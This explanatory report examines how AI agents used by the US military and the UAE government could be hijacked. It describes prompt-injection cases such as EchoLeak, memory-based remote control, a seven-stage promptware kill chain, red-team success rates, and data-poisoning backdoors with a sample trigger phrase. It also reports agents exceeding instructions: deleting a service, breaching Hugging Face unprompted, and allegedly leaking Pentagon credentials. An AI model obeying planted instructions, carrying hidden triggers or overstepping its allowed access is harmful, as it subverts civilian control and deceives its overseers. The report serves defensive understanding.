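# The risk to democratic government from AI systems that can be hacked or remotely instructed

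## What does it mean for an AI system to govern, and to be hijacked?

Governments and armed forces have begun to give artificial intelligence (AI) systems work that clerks, analysts and staff officers used to do, such as summarising intelligence, drafting reports, renewing permits and monitoring computer networks. These systems take instructions, mostly in ordinary language, and can take them from the wrong person. The risk to democratic government is that someone with no right to decide takes control of such a system and uses it to make the state act. How much harm this could do depends first on how much authority the system has, and governments are granting very different amounts.

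### Models and agents

A language model, such as Google's Gemini or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text. Its output can be an answer to a question or a command for other software, through which it can take actions.

The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training sets these numbers, and engineers cannot tell how the model will behave just by reading them. Anyone who can change the weights can change the behaviour of every copy that runs on them.

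Most organisations steer the model with a system prompt rather than by changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user's request. The US Army has a chatbot named Staff Sgt. Star, which according to MeriTalk answers recruiters' questions from a curated set of approved Army guidance. The operator of a tool like this might use the system prompt to tell the model to discuss only recruiting and to say so when the guidance has no answer.

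An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as answer. The software around the model gives it a task, and the model writes out a next step. The software carries out that step, such as opening a file or sending a message, and returns the result to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) lists replying to emails, updating software, and drafting reports from compiled sources as typical jobs.

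### Four levels of authority

A defence ministry considering whether to send a battalion to a tense border could use an AI system to advise, draft, decide or act. If the system advises, it summarises the intelligence and recommends for or against sending the battalion. If it drafts, it writes the movement order, which an officer reads, corrects and signs. If it decides, its output counts as the order, and the staff carry it out without asking anyone else. If it acts, it puts the order into effect itself by sending it to the units and booking the trains.

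Strictly speaking, an AI system governs when it decides or acts, meaning that the government treats its output as a decision or carries it out without a further decision. These levels apply to tasks more than to whole systems. The same agent may scan a network on its own but only advise on what to do about an intruder. The levels also describe formal authority, which can come to differ from practice. If a minister signs every draft unread, the drafting system is deciding, even if the rules assign the decision to the minister.

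### The American armed forces

The Pentagon's general AI service, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Gemini as its first model. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it at the end of August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has about three million military and civilian staff. A senior official said in September that more than two million people had used the service in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

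Much of the use officials have described is advising and drafting, but this is not trivial. Minutes after the launch, a user asked the chatbot about a hypothetical strike on a drug boat with survivors clinging to the wreckage. It answered that such a strike would clearly violate department policy and the laws of armed conflict, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* (2026). Someone who could secretly reverse that answer for every officer who asked would have real influence over the use of force, even without access to weapons.

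Staff can also build their own agents on GenAI.mil, without writing code, through a tool called Agent Designer. They built more than 103,000 of them in under five weeks, an official told Breaking Defense, and by mid-April were running about 180,000 agent sessions a week. Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and "staff estimates" of what an operation would require. A human user is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials speaking proudly of producing reports to Congress this way. Legislators supervise the armed forces partly by reading such reports, so the reviewer has to catch a model's mistake, or a sentence planted by a hijacker, before Congress relies on it.

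In April, the custom agents had clearance only for unclassified work. That limit may not last, because the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in the summer that he was looking at higher classification levels for GenAI.mil (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

Outsiders can easily misjudge an AI system's level of authority. In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon published a photograph of a naval officer's screen on which he appeared to be asking for help with an agent "to create a war". An unnamed official told Newsweek that the prompt referred to a Weekly Action Report, a routine summary of the week's work. Newsweek could not verify the prompt's last word from the image, but the official's explanation is probably right, since IBTimes UK notes that the same post praised agents for operational reporting and briefing preparation.

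In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) listed Agent Network among seven priority projects and described its scope as battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. By itself, the phrase could cover a system that acts as well as one that only supports human decisions.

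The department has since launched the project with a narrower description. According to the Department of War's launch notice, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets autonomously. This describes an advisory role, but the notice promises testing and oversight without reporting results from either. A commander who has seconds to choose among options that agents have written also depends a good deal on what the agents left out. In the January strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his commanders to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning an imperfect fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

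Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks for the Army, has gone further towards letting agents work. Some of its tools, such as NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, only advise. They turn raw network data into briefings for analysts and commanders, as Garrett (2026) describes in *Speed as a Weapon*. But in April the command set up Task Force Lexington to train agents for its human specialists' jobs. By August, 17 groups of agents were scanning the department's network every day, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*. Scanning is a modest kind of action. The command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* that he had turned no agents loose "to assume risk on their own behalf".

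In October Eubank said that all of this work still had a human in the loop, and that a governance board decides, task by task, whether an agent may continue without one. "In the loop" suggests closer oversight than this work gets, since each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken a support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). That is one example, from the man in charge of the programme, but if it held generally, a daily check would have to cover about three months of an officer's work.

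Eubank intends to loosen the controls. The Vanguard USA quotes him asking how the command can "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" and saying that none of the agents had yet strayed.

The same command is seeking a tool that would act with very little supervision. Documents obtained by The Intercept describe ECHOTRIBBLE, a planned program for agents that would enter an enemy's network, find targets, copy themselves to nearby devices and then erase themselves. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) adds that operators would set the initial triggers, that the agents would report back as little as possible, and that it is not publicly known whether a working version exists. This design would make hijacking harder to detect, because an agent that seldom reports back gives its owners few chances to notice that someone else has taken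 control of it.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies rather than a democracy, has used the boldest official language. In April 2026 its government announced that it would move half of its sectors and services to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", in the words of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said he would judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopted agentic AI.

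What the Cabinet has so far given AI for its own work is mostly an adviser's role. Sheikh Mohammed named a National Artificial Intelligence System as an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. The Cabinet later approved a set of 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation and put forward recommendations. At the same meeting it approved something harder to place, a system "to issue Cabinet decisions" with support from AI agents, for the sake of continuity and speed. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* mentions "a governed framework" but does not explain whether the agents would word a decision that ministers have taken, circulate it, or do more. The answer separates a drafting system from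 a governing one. (Albania has gone further in name, and given an AI system the title of minister.)

Plans for AI in public services still go well beyond current use. In mid-October officials were discussing how to connect ministries to FedAI, the national platform for agents, with a phased rollout to follow, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026). On 25 November the Cabinet approved the platform and reviewed the plan for Mira, an agent that anyone will be able to use to deal with the government from March 2027. Mira will start with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

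If Mira renews a permit with no official involved, it will be acting, and each renewal will affect one applicant. The English wording of the target had also softened by November. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes models "supported by" AI agents across half of government operations and no longer mentions autonomous decisions, though this may be a matter of translation.

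### Who may order a deployment

As far as the two governments have publicly described them, neither the American nor the Emirati programme gives an AI system legal power to order troops. Agent Network leaves the decision with commanders, the Army's cyber agents are not allowed to accept risk, and the Emirati announcements concern civilian business. There is so far no public example of an AI that lawfully commands an army, but the public record is incomplete because the Pentagon's January strategy has classified annexes and many governments publish nothing comparable.

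However, authority can shift without a change in the law. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano argue that the Pentagon's rapid adoption of commercial AI models is reconfiguring decision-making authority, even though the formal chain of command has not changed.

The chain of command exists to secure civilian control, the rule that elected or politically accountable civilians decide when the state uses armed force. In the United States it runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the senior commanders. An order is authorised if it comes from a person entitled to give it, concerns a matter within that person's powers, and reaches its recipients unaltered. Order authentication means checking who sent an order and whether it was altered, using codes, signatures or a call back to the sender.

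A hijacker can defeat civilian control on either side of that check. If the system can act, the hijacker might use it to move units without an authorised order, and authentication is the natural defence. If the system only advises, he might use it to persuade a minister that an attack is under way. The minister would then issue a genuine order, with correct codes and signatures, for a reason the hijacker invented. So even an AI system with the lowest level of authority can endanger civilian control, though the hijacker then needs a person to believe its advice.

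### Hijacking, error, misuse and overreach

Hijacking means making an AI system serve someone who has no authority over it. Technical access does not confer authority. A company that hosts a ministry's model may be able to change the model at will, but doing so to steer the ministry's decisions would be hijacking. A clerk who has permission to order fuel through a logistics agent would also be hijacking it by getting it to reroute an ammunition train. Methods of hijacking include hiding instructions in material that the system reads, tampering with the model before the government installs it, and altering it through the supplier's own updates.

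An error looks similar to a hijacking from the outside. Some agents on GenAI.mil analyse images and write reports on them. An agent that mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers because the picture is hazy has made an error that serves nobody, but if an enemy arranged the scene to cause that mistake, the enemy has hijacked the agent. The two reports could be identical, so an investigator would have to look for evidence that someone intended the mistake.

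Misuse by an authorised user is different from hijacking. A commander might have an AI agent draft a pretext for an order he knows is unlawful. He is entitled to instruct the agent, and it does as he asks. The wrong is in what he asks for, so better computer security would not prevent it.

Agents can also exceed their instructions without anyone directing them to. In a mild case, Breaking Defense cautiously reports that an Amazon agent assigned to upgrade a software service deleted it to start again, causing a 13-hour outage. In more serious incidents in summer 2026, agents with no instruction to attack anyone breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and Australian government computers, according to Help Net Security.

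The Vanguard USA mentions incidents in which agents from leading AI companies escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations. The agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to attack it. If a government's systems misbehaved during an international crisis, it might have to act before it knew whether the cause was an enemy, a traitor or the software itself. Hijacking and unprompted misbehaviour also need different remedies. Checking who gives an agent its orders can stop a stranger from steering it, but does not prevent the agent from exceeding its orders on its own.

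### One server, many weapons

The fear that a single hijacking could have very large effects is older than today's AI agents. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), written by 26 researchers from universities, companies and civil-society groups after a workshop in Oxford, notes that AI systems have weaknesses that people lack. For example, altering a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign can fool them. If a single AI system on a central server controls many robots, an attack on that system can make all of them fail together. Separate robots that run identical AI systems are not much safer if they meet the same input, because an input that makes one fail will make the others fail too. The worst case the report identifies in this category is an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which could lead to large-scale friendly fire or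 the targeting of civilians.

Brundage and colleagues wrote one sentence about this, without estimating its probability or explaining how the attacker would get into the server. Their argument was about scale. Soldiers make mistakes one at a time and for different reasons, and they may refuse an order, whereas copies of a program all fail in the same way. That argument still holds, but it is hard to tell whether anyone has built such a server.

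On the public evidence, none of the systems described above directs weapons from one point, but some office systems are centralized in this way. One popular agent on GenAI.mil may have thousands of users in a week, so whoever corrupted it would reach them all. In the Emirates, FedAI will give federal bodies a single gateway to their AI agents. WAM presents the gateway as a security measure. This is reasonable to a degree, because a government can guard, monitor and repair one entrance better than dozens. A single gateway would mean fewer break-ins, but any that succeeded would do more damage.

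*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes vulnerabilities that mostly involve doctored images, poisoned training data and badly specified goals. An agent built on a language model can have all of these vulnerabilities, and it also follows instructions written in ordinary language, sometimes in text that its operator didn't write.

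## How can an outsider slip instructions to an AI system already in use?

An outsider can put instructions in something the system will read, which is called prompt injection. This requires neither a password nor access to the model's weights. An agent that sorts a ministry's mail reads letters from anyone, so getting text in front of the model may be easier than getting the model to follow it.

### From planted text to action

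Suppose an official asks an AI agent to compare the bids for a fuel contract. The software around the model combines the system prompt, the official's request and the bids into one long text. In an annex, in print too faint for a person to notice, one bidder has added a paragraph instructing any AI system that reads it to rank this bid first and leave out the company's late deliveries. The model receives that paragraph as the same kind of text as the official's request.

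Most software keeps commands and data apart. Typing "delete" into a spreadsheet cell doesn't make the program delete anything. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that current agents generally lack this separation. The paper is from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. Agents have to combine the developer's trusted instructions with outside material in a single input. Developers train models to put the operator's instructions first and treat the outside material as information. This helps, but the training only instills a tendency, which a well-written passage can overcome.

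If the model follows the planted paragraph, the software carries out the next step as it would any other. The agent works with the official's permissions, so a file server or payment system receives a request from an account entitled to make it. If the agent only drafts the comparison, the official may still catch the problem.

Even a careful official might not notice that an AI system has followed an outsider's hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. Hidden text in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which still looks plausible to the user. The agent's log may record what happened, but such logs are usually too long and complicated for people to check.

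Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, had a flaw of this kind, known as EchoLeak. Copilot can search a user's mail and documents to answer questions. An attacker could exploit the flaw by sending an email with hidden instructions, which stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it along with other material. The instructions then made Copilot leak data, without the victim clicking on anything. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates EchoLeak to June 2025 and describes a similar flaw from that December in the business version of Google's Gemini, where an attacker only had to share a document or a calendar invitation.

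Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has named three conditions for using it to steal data. The system must read material from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive data, and be able to send information out. An agent that answers citizens' letters using a ministry's files meets all three, and it would be of little use if any were removed.

### From one message to remote control

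A single injection ends when the task ends, unless the attacker finds a way to make it last. Brodt and colleagues divide the longer attacks into seven stages, borrowing the military term "kill chain":

1. Initial access: the planted text enters the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or system prompt forbids.
3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked system looks for files, tools and accounts it can reach.
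4. Persistence: the instructions survive the end of the session.
5. Command and control: the system keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the instructions spread to other agents, users or programs.
7. Action on objective: the system steals, spends, deletes or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

Attackers can skip stages or combine them. Someone who already knows how an agent is set up has no need for reconnaissance, for example.

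Instructions planted in a document or email take effect only when the system happens to retrieve them, as in EchoLeak. They persist more strongly if they get into the assistant's long-term memory, the notes that some products keep about their users and add to every later conversation. The system then receives the attacker's instructions whatever the user asks.

To control an AI system remotely, an outsider needs it to retain instructions between conversations and fetch material from the internet. In an October 2024 demonstration, a researcher used a web page to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep checking a public page for new commands. Whoever edited that page could then change what the assistant did from one conversation to the next, while it still answered its user normally.

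Only two of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues reviewed involved remote control through prompts alone. One of them, an attack on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026, lasted only as long as the session. Attackers have an easier route when an agent can run programs. In several demonstrations, injected instructions got the agent to install ordinary malicious software, which then gave the attacker control of the computer without further use of the model.

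Attacks have also spread between systems. In March 2024 researchers built a worm that made email assistants copy the hostile text into outgoing messages, where it could infect the recipients' assistants. In another demonstration, a calendar invitation sent to a Google Assistant user let the attackers manipulate smart-home devices and secretly watch the user over video. The physical damage a hijacked agent can do depends on what its owner has connected to it.

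Brodt and colleagues give inconsistent counts of attacks with at least four stages. They report "at least" 21 in the abstract and "at least" 15 in the introduction, but the figures in their table add up to 22. The count of 15 probably covers only 2025 and January 2026, since the table has 15 for that period, seven for 2024 and none for 2023. No attack had more than five stages.

The trend is real in that researchers now know how to do things they could not do in 2023. But the authors chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by people looking for flaws, so the count does not show how often criminals or spies attempt such attacks. It would also leave out any successful attack by a spy agency that went unnoticed.

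### The American tests of January 2025

CAISI's early experiments used a model that is now several generations old, but one result matters for interpreting every later score. The experiments used AgentDojo, a test framework from the university ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and comes across material designed to make it do something else. The hijacking counts as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task.

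The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it. The team developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others it had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time on the held-back tasks. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, which they had not been designed for.

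The two measurements tested the same model and differed only in the effort put into attacking it. A low score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a system would fare against a foreign intelligence service, which has the resources to write new ones.

CAISI also looked separately at five tasks an attacker might attempt, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57%, but it varied widely by task. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program, which makes a conventional cyberattack possible, was among the easier tasks. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

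### The measurements of 2026

The largest public test is a competition that the security company Gray Swan first held at the end of 2025. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. To count, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. Dziemian and colleagues report that success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model was hijacked at least once, and competitors found a working attack against even Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

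These rates probably overstate how easily an ordinary attacker would succeed on a single try, because competitors could read the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. But they could not carry on a longer exchange with the agent and adjust to its answers, so the test leaves out attacks that build up slowly.

Attackers can also develop an attack on one model and use it against another. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks exploit weaknesses in how models generally follow instructions. A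 government that kept its own system away from the public would therefore not stop attackers from practising on other models.

Models have improved since then. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report released with the model in July 2026, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition to estimate the chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts. It was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. For the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, it was 16.5%, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it was 20.0%. However, Anthropic was testing its own model, and contestants had written the attacks in early 2026 against earlier models. Attacks written for Opus 5 might succeed more often, given the jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests.

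Anthropic ran a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 40 scenarios. An extra safeguard that inspects incoming material reduced that number to four. The attacker in this test had trained on older models. In a different test, where the agent worked through a graphical screen, the attacker could tune its attacks to the test cases. It succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios, which is a good result, though the sample is small.

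In web browsing tests with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes this as a possible breakthrough, but notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try. They are not a random sample, because attackers will look for whatever the scenarios left out.

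Attack success rates also vary a lot with the kind of work an agent does. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in one coding test. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, VentureBeat reported. A ministry that bought the model because of the coding result and then had it operate an old records system through a graphical interface would have badly underestimated the risk.

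VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 models. Only Anthropic had shown how the success rate of injection attacks rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no injection test. Because the Pentagon bars its staff from using Claude, outsiders have little public evidence about the models on GenAI.mil, though the Pentagon may have private results.

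Better evidence may be coming. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection. Gray Swan is also offering prizes for attacks on agents configured as companies deploy them, with their safeguards in place.

### What repeated attempts do to a small chance

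An attacker whose attempts each have only a few per cent chance of success can still be likely to succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per attempt, the chance of getting in at least once in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

Measured success rates are usually lower than this formula predicts. For example, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 99%. The table compares the formula with several of the tests.

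| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | over 99% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The main reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. An attack that always works in one scenario out of 20 and never works in the other 19 has an average success rate of 5%, and trying it 25 times in each scenario still gives 5%. Real attacks fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent attempts, because models respond with some randomness and a second try can succeed where the first failed.

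Outside the laboratory, an attacker's chances also depend on how each side responds to failed attempts. Attackers learn from failure and change their wording, which raises their chances. Defenders may notice a series of strange emails and block the sender, which lowers them. An attacker who has 25 tries against an office that never checks its logs is more likely to succeed than one whose second try sets off an alarm.

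If hostile text reached 1,000 of a government's agent sessions and each had a 0.2% chance of being hijacked, the average would be two hijackings, whether or not the sessions failed independently. If they did fail independently, the government would usually see a handful of hijackings at most. If they shared a weakness, it might see none for a long time and then a great many at once, as soon as someone found the right wording. Simultaneous failures are more dangerous, and they are likely when copies of one model read the same document.

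### A coding agent on a Pentagon network

On 29 October 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor from the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*, the contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the security controls of the normal login. It ran for two months before anyone identified it.

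WIRED's sources also said the agent appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* treats the credential leak as confirmed, but the other accounts of the report are more cautious, and no public document establishes whether it happened. The network was NIPRNet, which is unclassified and connected to the internet, though the system held information that the government restricts.

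Accenture rejects the allegations. It told WIRED that they had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", but did not name the investigators. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* points out that Accenture also left unclear whether it denies that the agent was connected at all. The Pentagon declined to comment on its networks.

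The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, had flagged the website for a flaw that could let attackers inject instructions into a coding agent and steal credentials. There is no public evidence that an outsider exploited this flaw or otherwise hijacked the agent. But if WIRED's sources are right, a single contractor looking for a quicker way to write code gave the agent an open internet connection and an administrator's powers, the two things a hijacker would want most.

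### Do isolated networks remove the danger?

The Pentagon keeps classified information on SIPRNet and top-secret material on JWICS, and neither is connected to outside networks. WIRED reported no indication that hackers had got into a classified system. Prompt injection might therefore seem to be a problem for office work that cannot reach the systems that matter most in a war.

On an isolated network, a hijacked agent cannot fetch new commands from the internet, so the kind of remote control shown on ChatGPT is impossible. It also cannot simply send stolen files to the attacker, because it lacks the third of Willison's conditions, a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker has to decide everything in advance, guess how the system works, and wait without learning whether the plan succeeded.

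Even an isolated network takes in information from outside, because intelligence analysts need to study foreign news, intercepted messages and captured documents, some of them written by an enemy. An enemy who expects an AI system to summarise his intercepted messages can put instructions in one, for example to play down a troop movement. If the system follows them, the minister who reads the summary will be misinformed. Isolation protects against this less well than it protects secrets, because nothing has to leave the network for the attack to work.

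Planted instructions can also have a delayed effect. Brodt and colleagues describe injections that activate only when a specific event occurs later in the conversation. An attacker without a live connection could use such a condition to control, at least roughly, when the instructions take effect.

An enemy attacking a secret network would know far less about it than the competitors in Gray Swan's tests knew about their targets, so his success rate should be lower than theirs. But the attacks that CAISI's red team wrote for a simulated office also worked in a simulated bank, and the competition produced attacks that worked in half of all scenarios with hardly any changes. It would therefore be unwise to rely on an attacker's ignorance of the target as a defence.

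How much an outsider could achieve depends on the authority of the system he reaches. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described the department's use of Claude in classified settings as closer to a chatbot than to an agent roaming freely. Claude was not connected to "effectors", the equipment that acts on the world, such as weapons. This protection came from how the Pentagon had set Claude up and would disappear if the department gave agents on the same networks more to do.

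Software also crosses into isolated networks. Developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet or JWICS, according to WIRED. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, warned that code could behave normally on the first network and do something malicious after the move. Nobody has reported that this happened in the Accenture case, but the first step, getting malicious code into a program, is feasible. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that prompt injection could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, add a hidden entrance to a program in a way that would pass human review.

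Whether reviewers at the border would catch such code depends on their skill and how much time they have. The Pentagon has had trouble with this before, with human engineers. In July 2025, ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* described "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised Microsoft engineers in China who helped maintain the department's computer systems. Many escorts knew much less about the work than the engineers did. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of them said. Someone who has to approve thousands of lines of code from an AI agent faces much the same difficulty.

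The AI model itself also has to enter the isolated network as a file. If someone has built a backdoor into it, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a chosen signal, the backdoor will enter too.

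## Can a model be corrupted before a government installs it?

Governments mostly buy large models from companies or download ones with published weights, so other people have chosen the training data, run the training and stored the result. Anyone who interferes at one of those stages could leave the government with a model that passes its tests but misbehaves when triggered. Researchers have planted simple hidden behaviours in models many times. There is much less evidence that a model can be made to serve an outsider persistently and with some cunning.

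### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. A sabotaged logistics model would plan poor routes for everyone who used it, so ordinary performance tests should catch the problem.

Subversion can take the form of political bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty. For example, a model that helps a foreign ministry follow a border crisis would favour one country's position in all its answers if it had a political bias. If it had a backdoor, it would assess the crisis fairly until a chosen phrase appeared in the material, then report that the troops across the border were only on exercise. If it had a secret loyalty, it would work out case by case, without needing a trigger phrase, which answer would help the party it serves, and answer honestly the rest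 of the time.

Banerjee and Aarne consider bias the least worrying of these, because a ministry can find it by asking the model many political questions. They acknowledge that people disagree about what a neutral answer is, and that removing a bias is harder than finding it. But a backdoor can stay dormant through any number of such questions. In one of their examples, a military drone works normally until it detects a certain marking on the battlefield, and then fails to engage.

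### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

In training, software feeds the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more likely. In data poisoning, an attacker includes passages that pair a rare phrase with a particular response, and the adjustments teach the model that pairing. The other passages still teach normal behaviour, so the model learns to give the special response only when the phrase, called the backdoor's trigger, is present.

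*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example, in which a model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But some of the training examples begin with the words "Quartz ledger:", and in those the model agrees with the user. After training, if a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers that it is Lima, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case the model confirms that it is Quito.

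An outsider can try to poison pre-training, the long first stage of training, because much of the text comes from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. But outsiders cannot tell whether a developer will collect their text or filter it out, and Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". Post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant, uses smaller and mostly private collections of examples. Poisoning these usually takes an insider or a contractor, who can target the attack much more precisely.

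In an ordinary program, a backdoor is an instruction that a programmer may find by reading the code, such as a line that lets the user in if the password matches a secret word. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that malware scanners can check the code that comes with a model. But the model's weights contain only numbers, and the numbers that carry a backdoor may also be used for the model's ordinary tasks.

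*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) traces how a trigger switches the output to another language in three models, the largest with 24 billion weights. The components that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those the models normally use to represent the output language, so an inspector looking for a separate set of components would not find one. Khilar found something similar with a method that detects traces of a trigger in certain weights. Resetting all of those weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

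### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch to find out how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained some ordinary prose, then the trigger, then random words. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

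The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models very hard to poison. These results suggest that an attacker instead needs a roughly fixed number of documents, whatever the model's size.

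The team saw the same pattern with other behaviours, including switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. The second behaviour was planted in post-training.

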